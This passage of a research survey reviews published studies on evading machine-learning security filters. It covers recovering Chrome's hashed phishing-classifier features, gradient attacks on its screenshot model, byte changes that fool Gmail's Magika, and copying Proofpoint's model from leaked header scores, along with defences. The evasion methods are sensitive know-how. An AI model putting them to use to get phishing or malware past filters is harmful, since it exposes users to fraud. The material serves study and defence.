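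The attackers in the mail experiments needed realistic samples mainly to estimate what a filter had learned. An attacker with a copy of Chrome can look up much of what its phishing classifier has learned. Studies from 2016, 2020 and 2023 all got phishing pages past the browser's classifiers without Google's training data. They used public data for other purposes, such as working out which words and addresses the model checked for.

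### Rules with hidden features

*Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) examined the classifier in Chrome 45. The browser first checked each address against Google's lists of known phishing and malware sites, then ran the classifier on unlisted pages. The lists always lag behind new phishing sites, so Chrome used the classifier to catch those not yet listed.

Google trained the classifier on its own servers, using about ten million web addresses it had analysed over the previous three months. It accepted at most 150 addresses a week from any one domain, similar to the limit Bursztein later recommended for mail filters. Liang and colleagues thought outsiders would find it very hard, if not impossible, to poison this data, so they attacked the finished model instead.

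The model was a logistic regression with 2,130 rules. Apart from the first, which is a constant, each rule combined one to four features. Some features described the address, some the structure of the page (such as whether it asks for a password), and others recorded phrases of up to five words. Chrome calculated a total L and converted it into a score between 0 and 1:

L = W₁ + Σ Wᵢ · Π Vᵢⱼ

score = e^L / (1 + e^L)

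Here Wᵢ is the weight of rule i, and Vᵢⱼ is the value of its j-th feature. Most features are 1 if present and 0 if absent, but a few are fractions, such as the share of links that lead to other sites. If any feature in a rule is absent, the product is 0 and the rule contributes nothing. Chrome treated a page as phishing if its score was at least 0.5, which means an L of at least 0.

The researchers could read the weights from the browser's memory with a debugging program, but Google had hidden the features by storing only their hashes. A hash is a code of fixed length that is easy to calculate from a piece of text but practically impossible to turn back into the text. Chrome hashed the features of each page it checked and compared the results with the stored hashes, so it never needed a readable list of them. An attacker could see that some feature had a weight of, say, −1.3 without knowing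 what the feature was.

### Public data as a source of guesses

Hashing gives little protection to text that people can guess. Liang and colleagues hashed large numbers of candidate words and addresses and looked for matches. They recovered 426 of the 563 features based on addresses, using candidates from old phishing sites, popular legitimate sites and a database of more than two million addresses.

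The researchers recovered 292 of the 432 phrases in under nine hours using collections of text in seven languages. They then generated combinations of letters instead of using any text, and recovered 281 phrases in about 16 hours. An attacker with no data could therefore have identified almost two-thirds of the phrases, but would have needed more time. All the methods together recovered 375.

In total, the researchers recovered every feature of 1,807 rules (84.8%), some of the features of another 196, and none of the features of the remaining 127. They fully recovered a somewhat smaller share of the strongest rules: 77 of the 100 that lowered the score most and 66 of the 100 that raised it most.

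They then collected 100 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public site where people report phishing, and tried both options that Graham had described for spam. Adding features that Chrome associated with legitimate pages worked for all 100. Using only structural features, the researchers needed to add 2.2 per page on average and never more than six. With phrases alone, they needed 3.7 on average and at most 17. Removing incriminating features also worked for every page, and five removals were always enough.

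One of the pages imitated a bank's login page and scored 0.9986, or an L of about 6.6. Adding six phrases reduced the score to 0.2784, or an L of about −1.0, so each phrase lowered L by about 1.25 on average. Removing four phrases instead reduced the score to 0.4591, just below the threshold.

Google's developers had argued that such attacks would be limited or take a lot of effort, because a disguised page would no longer work properly or look like the page it imitated. Liang and colleagues answered that an attacker could hide the additions from visitors with very little effort. They do not report a response from Google.

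Their success rate applies only to the classifier. A page that evades it can still end up on Google's list if someone reports its address. But Chrome's classifier was a local version of the one Google used on its servers to maintain the list, so the researchers expected a disguised page to be more likely to stay off the list too, though they did not test this. Staying off the list would matter beyond Chrome, since Firefox and Safari also used it.

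### How much of the model an attacker needs

In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) repeated the attack on a later version of the browser with three simulated attackers. The white-box attacker knew the rules and their weights, the grey-box attacker knew only the rules, and the black-box attacker knew neither. None knew anything about the training data or procedure.

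All three attackers could see the exact score of every version they tried, because the researchers had compiled their own copy of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, and made it print the score. This advantage is realistic when the filter runs on the attacker's own computer. It makes the "black-box" attacker much stronger than a spammer with a test account, who sees no scores.

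To recover the rules, Lei and colleagues took their guesses from 3,000 phishing sites, 15,000 legitimate sites and about 2.6 million addresses of phishing pages. They identified 878 of 995 hashed features in 12.3 hours, while the 2016 study identified 801 in 25.7 hours. Some of the additional phrases contained numbers or Arabic text, which the earlier collections had missed. Realistic samples therefore worked modestly better than general text.

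The 2020 study found the same number of rules as the 2016 study, and the same number of hashed features of each kind. This suggests that Google hardly changed the set of rules between the two versions, although it may have changed the weights. An attacker who recovered the features once could probably have kept using them for years.

The white-box attacker chose whichever change would lower the score most. The grey-box attacker tried changes to the known features and kept those that helped. The black-box attacker altered elements of the page and, if that was not enough, added random elements from legitimate sites. The researchers limited all three to changes that left the page working and looking as before, and screenshots of the altered pages matched the originals exactly. They also published an example in which the 2016 method visibly damaged a page.

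They then tried some of the altered pages on TrafficLight, a browser extension from the security company Bitdefender. Part of TrafficLight runs on Bitdefender's servers, and the company has not published how it works. The second column below gives the average for pages that started with a score between 0.9 and 1.

| Attacker | Chrome features changed per page | Pages that evaded Chrome's classifier | Pages that evaded TrafficLight |
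|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 1.7 | 305 of 305 | 0 of 32 |
| Grey-box | 6.9 | 305 of 305 | 16 of 32 |
| Black-box | 7.5, by altering existing elements | 305 of 305 | 26 of 32 |

Knowing the rules of Chrome's classifier mainly saved attackers effort. The black-box attacker evaded the classifier with 298 pages by altering existing elements, but had to add more than 500 elements to each of the other seven pages. All three attacks still averaged less than a second per page.

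The white-box attacker, who knew the most about Chrome, did worst against TrafficLight. Lei and colleagues explain that the white-box attack made a few small changes tailored to Chrome's rules, and these changes had no effect on a different filter. The black-box attack changed more of the page, including parts that Chrome's classifier did not use. The result fits Biggio and colleagues' advice to push the score as low as possible, not just below the threshold.

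The transfer test was small because TrafficLight had recognised only 32 of the 305 original pages. It also lacked a comparison with pages altered heavily at random, without using Chrome's scores, so some of the 26 successes may have come from the amount of change alone.

The attacks succeeded against every page that Chrome's classifier flagged, but it flagged only 305 of the 3,000 phishing sites the researchers started with. About nine in ten phishing pages in this sample therefore got past it without any attack.

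### Comparing new pages with known phishing pages

Lei and colleagues also proposed a defence called Pelican. It compares a new page with phishing pages that the classifier has recently caught, and calculates how much of a known page's structure reappears in the new one. Adding invisible elements does not lower this figure, because the original elements are still there. Pelican recognised all 915 altered pages, three for each of the 305 originals.

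In this test, Pelican had the original of every altered page. An attacker with a private copy of the classifier could test every version offline and publish only the final one, so Pelican would have nothing to compare it with. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. The test also included no legitimate pages, even though a phishing page is often structured much like the login page it copies. Pelican would need a reliable list of genuine sites to avoid blocking the real login pages, and its design includes such a list.

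The researchers also suggested removing weak rules from the classifier. Some rules contained only features that also appeared in a larger rule, so an attacker who added the larger rule's features lowered the score twice. They switched off these rules and attacked 50 pages that they had built to be difficult to disguise. For pages with scores of 0.9 or more, the black-box attacker then needed an average of 3,015 steps instead of 1,332. For pages just above the threshold, the average rose only from 212 to 221. The change slowed attacks but did not prevent any, and it did not affect the verdict on any of the 305 phishing pages or 15,000 legitimate ones.

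### From readable rules to screenshots

Liang and colleagues had recommended replacing the rules with a deep neural network, which combines its inputs in so many steps that nobody can tell which word or element a particular weight refers to. They expected that an attacker who extracted the whole network would still not know what to change.

Google later added a neural network to Chrome that analysed images of pages rather than their text. Miao, Feng and colleagues, including three of the 2016 researchers, tested it in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023). By then a page had to pass the list of known addresses, the older classifier and the new image classifier.

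For the image classifier, Chrome shrinks a screenshot of the page to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it to 224 by 224 and passes it to a network with 55 hidden layers. The network returns one score for harmless pages and 18 for different kinds of phishing. Chrome treats the page as suspicious if any of the 18 phishing scores exceeds its threshold. Google had hashed the category names, but the results suggested that the categories corresponded to frequently imitated companies, such as Microsoft and Netflix.

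Miao and colleagues did not need to understand the network's weights, because an attacker with a copy of a neural network can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. These effects, together called a gradient, show which way to adjust every pixel. Google had simplified the network in Chrome to make it run quickly, and gradients could not be calculated from the simplified version. The researchers rebuilt it in a form that allowed this, and checked on 20 pages that the two versions gave the same verdicts.

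They then changed pixels that affected the score but that a person was unlikely to notice. Because Chrome shrinks the screenshot, they also had to find a full-size page that would shrink to the altered image. A 1,920-by-1,080-pixel screen has 900 pixels for every one in the small image, so they could spread each change over many pixels and make it fainter.

The test used 135 phishing pages from two public collections, all of which the image classifier had caught. After the changes, all 135 evaded it. For 20 pages, the researchers also had to get past the older classifier, and the 2016 method still worked. Preparing an image took an average of 10.7 minutes on an ordinary processor. The researchers hosted the attack pages locally to keep them off the public internet, and they modified a copy of Chromium to check local pages, which the browser normally skips.

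They also showed 23 computer science students original and altered pages for five seconds each and asked them to point out anything abnormal. The students correctly identified 34.0% of the altered pages and wrongly objected to 33.1% of the originals, so they were apparently guessing much of the time. The two figures are not fully comparable, because an answer about an altered page counted as correct only if the student pointed to a changed area and nothing else.

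### Two defences for the image classifier

Miao and colleagues tried adversarial training. They added 50 of their 135 altered pages, correctly labelled, to the training data, and the retrained classifier caught all of the other 85. They also tried smoothing the screenshot to remove small irregularities before the network analysed it. This needed no retraining, and the classifier caught 92 of the 135 altered pages.

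They did not measure how either defence affected legitimate pages. A classifier can catch every altered page by flagging more pages of all kinds, and smoothing removes details that may distinguish a real login page from a copy. For a browser used by billions of people, even a small rise in false alarms would be a serious problem.

The altered pages in the test also came from an attack on the old version of the classifier. If Google released a retrained version, the attacker would receive it with everyone else and could calculate new gradients. Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters had a similar problem, but an attacker targeting Chrome can start again without contacting the defender. Miao and colleagues therefore recommend frequent retraining and do not claim a permanent solution. Neither their study nor the 2016 study reports a response from Google.

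### Why the filter runs in the browser

Google could keep the model secret by checking every page on its servers, but Chrome would then have to send Google the content of each page a user opened, including private ones, and wait for an answer. A local check is faster and reveals less to Google. It also covers pages that Google has never visited, since the browser analyses whatever the user has received. Liang and colleagues say Chrome has a local copy of the model because it needs to recognise unknown pages in real time.

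A filter that a determined attacker can evade is still useful against attackers who don't try to evade it. Chrome's phishing detection produced more than 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022, according to Miao and colleagues.

When the older classifier flags a page, Miao and colleagues explain, Chrome reports the page to Google and blocks it only if Google confirms the verdict. This protects legitimate sites from the small local model's mistakes. It also lets Google use other information it has about the site without shipping that information to attackers in the browser.

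The confirmation step does little against the attacks described here, however. If a disguised page passes the local check, Chrome does not report it, and the server never runs its better-informed check. Google then has to find the page another way, such as through its own scans or a user's complaint. A server-side filter that examined every page would remove this weakness and force attackers to reveal their tests, but it would be slower and less private than the local filter.

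In May 2025, Google announced a feature that keeps this division of work. Chrome would run Gemini Nano, a small language model, on users' computers to look for fake technical-support pages. The feature was first available to people who had turned on Enhanced Protection, a stricter security setting. The model reads a suspicious page and extracts information such as its apparent purpose, and Google's servers make the final decision. An attacker can study the part that runs locally but not the part on Google's servers. The evasion rates from 2016 to 2023 do not apply to this system, because those attacks targeted scoring rules and shrunken screenshots. Those rates may no longer describe the older classifiers either, because Google can send Chrome a new model at any time.

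### A public model inside Gmail

Google had also published a model that it used in Gmail, and in that case it changed the system after researchers demonstrated an attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem and the fix. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and they had the Gmail team's permission.

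The public model, Magika, identifies the type of a file, such as a PDF or a spreadsheet, so that Gmail can send the file to a scanner specialised in that type. The scanners, which decide whether an attachment is dangerous, were not public. But if Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malicious PDFs. Gmail was using the same parameters as the published version, so an attacker had perfect knowledge of this one component.

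Magika examines only 1,536 bytes of a file, from its beginning, middle and end. Nasr and colleagues used gradients to choose which of these bytes to change, and changed only those they could alter without damaging the file. By changing 13 bytes, they misled Magika in 90% of cases across seven common file types.

Getting malware through Gmail took more than misleading Magika. The researchers demonstrated the complete attack by sending one malicious PDF to their own account. They chose a file that popular antivirus programs did not detect, and had to remove the ".pdf" ending from its name because Gmail otherwise sent it to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. A recipient might have trouble opening a file without that ending, or be suspicious of it. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack was possible, but not that it would have worked often.

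The researchers then tested how much replacing Gmail's copy with a private model would help. The simulated attacker had to train surrogate models on 20 million files from public sources similar to Google's. When the private model differed from a surrogate only in the random elements of training, an attack that changed ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with about 90% against the published model. Attackers could regain most of the lost success rate by training many surrogates and looking for changes that worked against all of them.

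This comparison does not show what happens when the attacker has unsuitable data, because the surrogates were trained on suitable files. Such files are easier to collect than other people's legitimate mail.

Nasr and colleagues also measured how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, a question the Chrome study had left open. Training the private model to withstand 10 changed bytes reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training it to withstand 15 reduced it to below 90%. They rejected the method because of this loss and because an attacker could train surrogates in the same way.

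The defence Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model analyses them. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies many rounds. Full encryption would destroy the patterns the model needs, but one round preserves enough of them and adds less than a microsecond per file. An attacker without the key can train surrogates only with other keys, and a change that misleads those models usually has a different effect on Gmail's. Even with 512 surrogates, an attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

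The key protects Gmail because it stays on Google's servers. An attacker who obtained both the key and the private model could attack as before, and one who could send enough test files might succeed without the key. Chrome could not use the same defence for a classifier that runs entirely in the browser, because the browser would need the key to check a page, so every attacker would receive a copy.

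## Scores leaked in message headers: Proofpoint, 2019

Proofpoint sells its mail filter to organisations, so an outsider can't study it by installing a free copy, as they can with Chrome. But in 2019 the filter was writing numerical scores into the headers of the messages it checked. Two security researchers collected these scores and used them to train a copy of the scoring model, without seeing any of Proofpoint's training data.

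The copy reportedly helped them write messages that the real filter scored more favourably. It is much less clear whether such messages would have kept reaching inboxes, because the scores came from only one part of Proofpoint's product.

### From message headers to a surrogate model

Nick Landers and Will Pearce worked for Silent Break Security as consultants who imitate attackers. Their talk *42* (2019), given at the DerbyCon security conference on 7 September, discussed how such consultants could use machine learning. The talk's abstract does not mention Proofpoint, but they described the code they published with it as "designed to attack ProofPoint's e-mail scoring system". AI Incident Database's *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019) reproduces that description.

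Senders do not normally see the headers that a recipient's filter adds. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that some customers' systems revealed them in bounce messages, which are notices of failed delivery. When someone wrote to an address that did not exist, the filter on these systems scored the message and passed it to the organisation's own mail server. The server could not deliver the message and returned a bounce that included the header with the scores, so the sender could see them without an account behind the filter.

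The header contained several scores. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a web page that draws on records from the research organisation MITRE, the researchers checked how the scores correlated and chose one that seemed to be the filter's overall rating of a message. This score was usually between 1 and 999, and a higher number meant a safer message. They trained a neural network to predict it from a "bag of words", a list of the words in a message that ignores their order. They then searched the network for words that raised or lowered the score, and used the results to write messages for the real filter.

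Neither the official vulnerability record nor Proofpoint's reply specifies which mail the researchers used or how many messages they scored. The case therefore does not show whether old public mail would be enough to build such a copy, or how many samples an attacker would need.

### Why a score reveals more than a verdict

A small invented filter shows why the scores were so useful. It adds up the weights of three words, A, B and C, and blocks a message if the total is 0 or more. (Proofpoint's scale ran the other way, with high scores for safe mail.) An attacker sends three messages and sees their scores:

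| Words in the message | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | Blocked |
| B and C | −1 | Passed |
| A and C | 2 | Blocked |

Each score gives an equation: A + B = 5, B + C = −1 and A + C = 2. The scores add up to 6, which includes each weight twice, so the three weights add up to 3. Subtracting each equation from this total gives C = −2, A = 4 and B = 1, so the attacker now knows the whole model.

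For n words, the equations have the form

s = Xw

where s lists the n scores, w lists the n unknown weights, and each row of X records which words one message contains. If the n equations are independent, they have exactly one solution, w = X⁻¹s. A second message containing only A and B would not help, because it would repeat the first equation. If the filter also adds a constant to every score, the attacker needs one more message.

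An attacker who saw only the verdicts could not work out the weights, because 4, 1 and −2 produce the verdicts in the table, but so do 3, −1 and 0. B is evidence of spam in the first set and evidence of ham in the second, so the attacker would not know whether adding it helps. A verdict has two possible values, so it conveys at most one bit of information, while a score with 999 possible values can convey almost ten. With scores, an attacker can also measure the effect of a word in any message, whereas Lowd and Meek's 2005 query attacks first had to find messages close to the threshold.

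A real filter is harder to copy. It uses thousands of words along with other evidence, and it may combine them in ways that a sum cannot represent. An attacker can then collect many scores and look for the model with the smallest total error,

Σ (sᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ))²

where sᵢ is the real score of message xᵢ and ĝ(xᵢ) is the surrogate's estimate. A surrogate that sees only words, like the one in this case, treats the influence of everything else as noise.

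Even with the scores, the attacker needs suitable messages. If two words always appear together in the attacker's mail, the scores show their combined effect but not which of them matters. The attacker also can't learn a useful weight for a word that never appears in that mail. Old mail does become more useful, because the scores come from the current filter. An attacker could submit twenty-year-old business mail and learn how the filter treats ordinary office vocabulary, though not the names and terms used by a particular victim.

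### A vulnerability number for a learned model

On 30 March 2020, more than six months after the talk, the problem received the identifier CVE-2019-20634 under Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a system that gives security flaws unique numbers. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* says that anyone who collects the header scores can build a copy of the model and use it to write emails "that receive preferable scores". It says the attacker's goal is to deliver malicious email, but does not claim that anyone has done so.

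A flaw can receive a CVE number without being serious. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) explain in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that the CVE programme has no strict definition of a vulnerability and leaves most decisions to the organisations that assign the numbers. A separate system, CVSS, rates severity from 0 to 10. The vulnerability-monitoring service Intruder lists the Proofpoint flaw at 3.7 (low) on CVSS version 3.1 and at 4.3 on the older version 2.0.

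Both ratings count only a limited loss of confidentiality, which is the leak of the scores themselves. They leave out anything an attacker might do with the scores, so the low figure does not measure how well the attack works. If the rating also counted a limited loss of integrity, because harmful mail could get past the filter, the version 3.1 formula would give 4.8, which is in the medium range.

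The record also shows how poorly a learned model fits a system designed for ordinary software. Spring and colleagues describe how security scanners identify a program's version and look up its known flaws, so that the owner can install a newer version. OpenCVE (2020), which republishes the records, describes the affected product as Proofpoint Email Protection "through 2019-09-08", which is a date rather than a version number. The date probably comes from the publication of the researchers' code, since Ecosyste.ms' *Proof-Pudding* dates the repository to the early hours of 9 September in universal time, when it was still 8 September in the United States. Proofpoint's reply lists all versions as affected and does not name a corrected one. The record also files the flaw under "Incorrect Comparison", a type of programming error, although the filter had disclosed too much information.

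Spring and colleagues, from a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, asked in a thought experiment what would happen if weaknesses in learned models regularly received CVE numbers. They thought the numbers could improve communication between the academics who find such weaknesses and the people who run the systems. In Proofpoint's case, the number at least prompted a public reply with instructions for customers.

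### Proofpoint's reply

Proofpoint did not deny that someone could copy the scoring model. It gave the flaw the same rating of 3.7, which fell to 3.5 once it recorded that the report was confirmed, working attack code was available and the remedy was temporary. Proofpoint mainly argued that the attack would give favourable results only under conditions that its customers rarely met.

Proofpoint's first point was that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. At that rate, an attacker who collected scores for a week would get them from about 2,000 versions of the rules. How much this matters depends on how much each update changes, which Proofpoint did not say. A rule against a new spam campaign may not change the weights of ordinary words. Someone could have tested Proofpoint's claim by scoring the same messages again after a day, a week and a month, but neither the vulnerability record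 nor Proofpoint's reply mentions such a test.

Proofpoint's second point was that the researchers had copied only one of its spam engines, MLX. It said that the vast majority of customers also used a newer engine, the Stateful Composite Scoring Service, which updated its model in real time and separately for each recipient. This is the strongest part of the reply, because a copy built from mail to many addresses cannot reproduce a model that differs for every recipient. Graham thought for much the same reason that spammers could not guess which words mattered in a personal filter. But a message could get past the second engine without being designed to. Proofpoint gave no figures for how often that engine caught messages that MLX had scored well, and customers without it had less protection.

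The company also said that the researchers had modelled an interim score, which the product did not use directly to block spam. This weakens any claim that a better score meant delivery. The score is still relevant, because an interim score can contribute to the final one, and the researchers had chosen it for its correlation with the others. The correlation they found in their collected messages might not hold for messages altered specifically to improve the interim score, so only the filter's final decisions on such messages could show whether a better interim score helped them get through.

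Lastly, Proofpoint said that its recommended settings included Recipient Verification, which rejects mail to non-existent addresses before it reaches the customer's own server, so that no bounce message returns the scores. This closes the route that Proofpoint described, but only for customers who use the setting. MLX, unlike the newer engine, apparently did not have a separate model for each recipient. If customers shared a model, scores leaked by one careless organisation would have helped an attacker against all the others.

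Recipient Verification also doesn't stop people who can read mail behind the filter, such as an employee or an intruder in a hijacked account, from seeing the scores. Removing the header would stop them too. Proofpoint listed this as an optional measure and said that it didn't affect how well the product worked. Customers mainly used the header to see how the filter had scored a message, so they would lose some convenience without it.

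Finally, Proofpoint stressed that MLX detected only spam, not viruses or malware, and that its separate product against targeted attacks was unaffected. A message with a malicious attachment would therefore face other checks even if MLX gave it a favorable score. In its reply, Proofpoint did not mention phishing messages without malware.

### A bypass without delivery figures

Some public descriptions claim more than the vulnerability record does. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, says the researchers used the copy "to bypass the live system" and that their messages went undetected. AVID (2023), another database of AI flaws, repeats this summary almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation. MITRE classifies the case as an exercise by researchers, not as an incident in which someone caused harm.

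MITRE's summary omits how many messages the researchers sent, how many arrived, and whether the receiving organisation used the second engine. It also includes no comparison between the altered messages and unaltered ones. The copy plausibly helped raise the interim score, since Proofpoint accepted the report as confirmed. But apparently nobody has measured whether the messages got past the full product, or how long the copy remained useful as Proofpoint updated its rules.

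### Ordinary security measures instead of a robust model

A company could respond to such an attack by training a robust model, which is hard to mislead even for an attacker who has a good copy of it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should try other measures first. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and a robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary data.

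They express this trade-off in a simple model. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary filter, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary filter succeeds, while the robust filter is wrong about attacks only as often as about anything else. If all mistakes cost the same, the two filters do equally well when

z = A · p

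If the ordinary filter is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust filter may lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. This minimum doesn't account for the cost of its additional training. If robustness lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, the saving per message is only 0.45% of the cost of one mistake, and that saving has to cover the training.

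The result changes greatly if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If it costs k times as much, their equation becomes

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

When k is 10 and the other figures stay the same, the robust filter can lose up to 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and still be worth using. One fraudulent payment request can easily cost a company more than ten missed advertisements would. The model also uses a single accuracy figure, although sending a customer's order to the spam folder does not cost the same as letting an advertisement through. Whether a robust mail filter is worth using depends on costs and attack rates that few outsiders know.

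Raff and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk without changing how the model learns. A service can require registration or payment before it answers queries. It can add rules written by people, or retrain the model often enough that a copy soon goes out of date. It can also have experts check a random sample of its decisions to estimate the highest plausible rate of undetected attacks. For example, if they find no attacks in 300 randomly chosen messages, the true share is probably below 1%.

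A mail filter can use most of these measures, but it cannot demand payment or registration from every stranger who sends a message. Proofpoint recommended measures that limit what senders learn without restricting who may send. They require no retraining and do not make the filter less accurate, but they leave the model's weaknesses in place for anyone who finds another way to study it.

The survey examined eight published cases, most of them from MITRE's catalogue, and concluded that the Proofpoint case needed no particular remedy because the researchers had not attacked the other parts of the system. It based this conclusion on Proofpoint's own reply, so the conclusion is only as reliable as that reply. The conclusion also applies to the whole product in 2020, and customers who relied on MLX alone did not have the same protection.

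Raff and colleagues are also sceptical about model theft, because they think a thief could usually build a model more easily and the copy would never be better than the original. That argument applies to someone who wants to sell a competing product, but Landers and Pearce wanted a copy to find out what the original would accept, and an imperfect one could be enough for that. Copying can apparently be worthwhile even for competitors. In a February 2026 report included in MITRE's catalogue, the AI company Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy abilities of its Claude models.

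Their rating of poisoning attacks as unrealistic also fits mail badly, given the false reports that spammers sent to Gmail. One defence the survey proposes is to digitally sign each training example and its label so that nobody can alter them later. This would not stop false reports, because the spammer supplies the wrong label before anyone signs it.

Raff and colleagues do recommend robust models in some situations, including for governments, banks and companies whose models customers use in their own products. They discuss the antivirus program Cylance, which researchers deceived by adding text associated with harmless software to malicious files. The researchers could work out which text to add because the company sold the program to home users, and anyone who bought it also had the model. The company therefore could not solve the problem by removing a header. Raff and colleagues call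 this a rediscovery of the attack that Lowd and Meek had tried on spam filters, and consider a robust model one of the few workable defences.

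## Phishing pages in the wild: evasion without training data

An outsider can collect recent examples of both legitimate and phishing pages, because legitimate websites, unlike legitimate mail, are public, and phishers have to put their pages where victims can open them. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) say that recent, labelled data for phishing website filters are not difficult to acquire, compared with other areas of security that use machine learning.

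Attackers could use these pages to train accurate surrogate models, but researchers who examined real evasive pages have so far mostly found simple changes that an attacker could make without any model.

### Public feeds and site rankings

Researchers commonly take phishing pages from feeds such as PhishTank and legitimate pages from rankings of popular sites. A collection that Chiew and colleagues released in 2018 has 15,000 pages from PhishTank and 15,000 from sites in the Alexa ranking. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) used this collection in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* because it includes each page's images and style files, which other collections lack. In September 2023, its pages still resembled the current versions of the sites. They trained a detector on 80% of the pages. On the rest, it caught 98% of the phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of the legitimate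 ones.

The feeds have gaps, because they contain only pages that somebody has found and recognised as phishing. *Inside a Phisher's Mind* (2018) examined more than 2,300 phishing kits, ready-made packages for setting up phishing sites, and found rules that block visitors from particular security organisations. A crawler run by one of those organisations might save an error message instead of the phishing page. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies before employees reported them. To analyse them, the researchers had to build a tool that could overcome cloaking, the practice of showing harmless content to suspected investigators.

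A feed also lists a failed attack and a very successful one as one page each. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest et al., 2020) reports that the largest 10% of attacks in its data accounted for 89.13% of targeted victims. A filter that catches most of the pages in a feed may therefore protect a much smaller share of the people at risk.

Rankings of popular sites list websites, not individual pages. If a researcher saves only the home pages, few of the legitimate examples will have a login form, while most of the phishing pages will. A filter could then score well just by detecting login forms, but it would block real login pages. The rankings also leave out most small businesses.

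*PhreshPhish* (2025), a public collection of phishing and legitimate pages, addresses some of these weaknesses. Each page was loaded in a real browser, and automated rules and human reviewers checked the results. The training pages predate the test pages, and the test set excludes pages whose resemblance to the training data could make the test too easy. The collection also includes test sets with different proportions of phishing.

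The proportion of phishing pages matters because they are rare in ordinary browsing. When half of all pages are phishing, about 96% of the alarms from the detector that Yuan and colleagues trained are correct. If only one page in 1,000 were phishing, about 2.4% would be. A company that protects real users therefore has to set a much stricter threshold for raising an alarm, which lets more phishing pages through.

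### Pages that a commercial detector was unsure about

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a security company, called "Sigma" in the paper, detects phishing pages. Its detector compares a page's appearance with the genuine sites of well-known brands. If the page is not one of those sites, the detector calculates a confidence score for whether the page imitates one. It treats pages with high scores as phishing and pages with low scores as harmless. Pages in between go into a queue for human analysts, and users can still open them while they await review.

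In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied pages from a queue of this kind to learn whether criminals use the methods that researchers publish, such as gradient-based attacks. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no real incident of that type. They then asked a well-known security company for data from its working detector.

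In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Yuan and colleagues later described these pages as having evaded it, but they were borderline cases that experts had to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and released screenshots of 100 pages. Two researchers looked at each page and inferred what might have caused the uncertainty. The counts below, which Yuan and colleagues reprinted, add up to 147 because some pages showed more than one tactic.

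| Apparent tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an unusual style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

An attacker could use any of these tactics without training data, a surrogate model or queries to the detector. The attacker would only need to guess that the detector looks for familiar logos and company names. Some attackers may not have been trying to evade the detector, since a blurry logo can also result from careless copying. Apruzzese and colleagues attributed most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted.

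A much larger study found similar weaknesses. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) tested six detectors on more than 450,000 real phishing sites and manually analysed 6,000 failures. Removing the logo defeated detectors that identify a brand by its logo. Some detectors also relied on fixed lists of brand images, which became outdated when a company changed its logo or redesigned its site. A phisher who copies the new design then benefits from the outdated list.

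Visible changes to a phishing page can reduce the number of people it deceives. Yuan and colleagues showed screenshots to 470 people. Half saw ordinary phishing pages and half saw evasive ones, each mixed with legitimate pages. Participants recognised the evasive pages from the security company more easily than ordinary phishing pages. The researchers had also altered some pages themselves to get past their own detector. Pages with three of the four types of change deceived people about as well as unaltered phishing pages did, but pages with spelling mistakes were easier to recognise.

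The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they were probably more suspicious than usual. Draganovic and colleagues did not tell their 126 participants what the study was about. Some of Sigma's evasive pages deceived almost everyone, including IT experts, but most people easily recognised other evasive pages.

### Attacks that the sample could miss

The 100 pages came from the uncertain cases, so the sample over-represents attacks that only partly worked. An attacker with a good surrogate model could follow the advice of Biggio and colleagues and push the score well past the threshold. The detector would then classify the page as harmless with high confidence, and the page would never enter the analysts' queue, from which the sample was drawn.

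Some evasion methods are also hard or impossible to see in a screenshot. Miao and colleagues made changes to screenshots that students could barely distinguish from the originals, and a researcher trying to explain why a detector failed might miss them too. If a page had both a blurry logo and an invisible pattern, the researcher would record the logo as the cause. Changes to the page's code that don't affect its appearance would not show up in a screenshot at all, although they would matter less to a detector that works from images.

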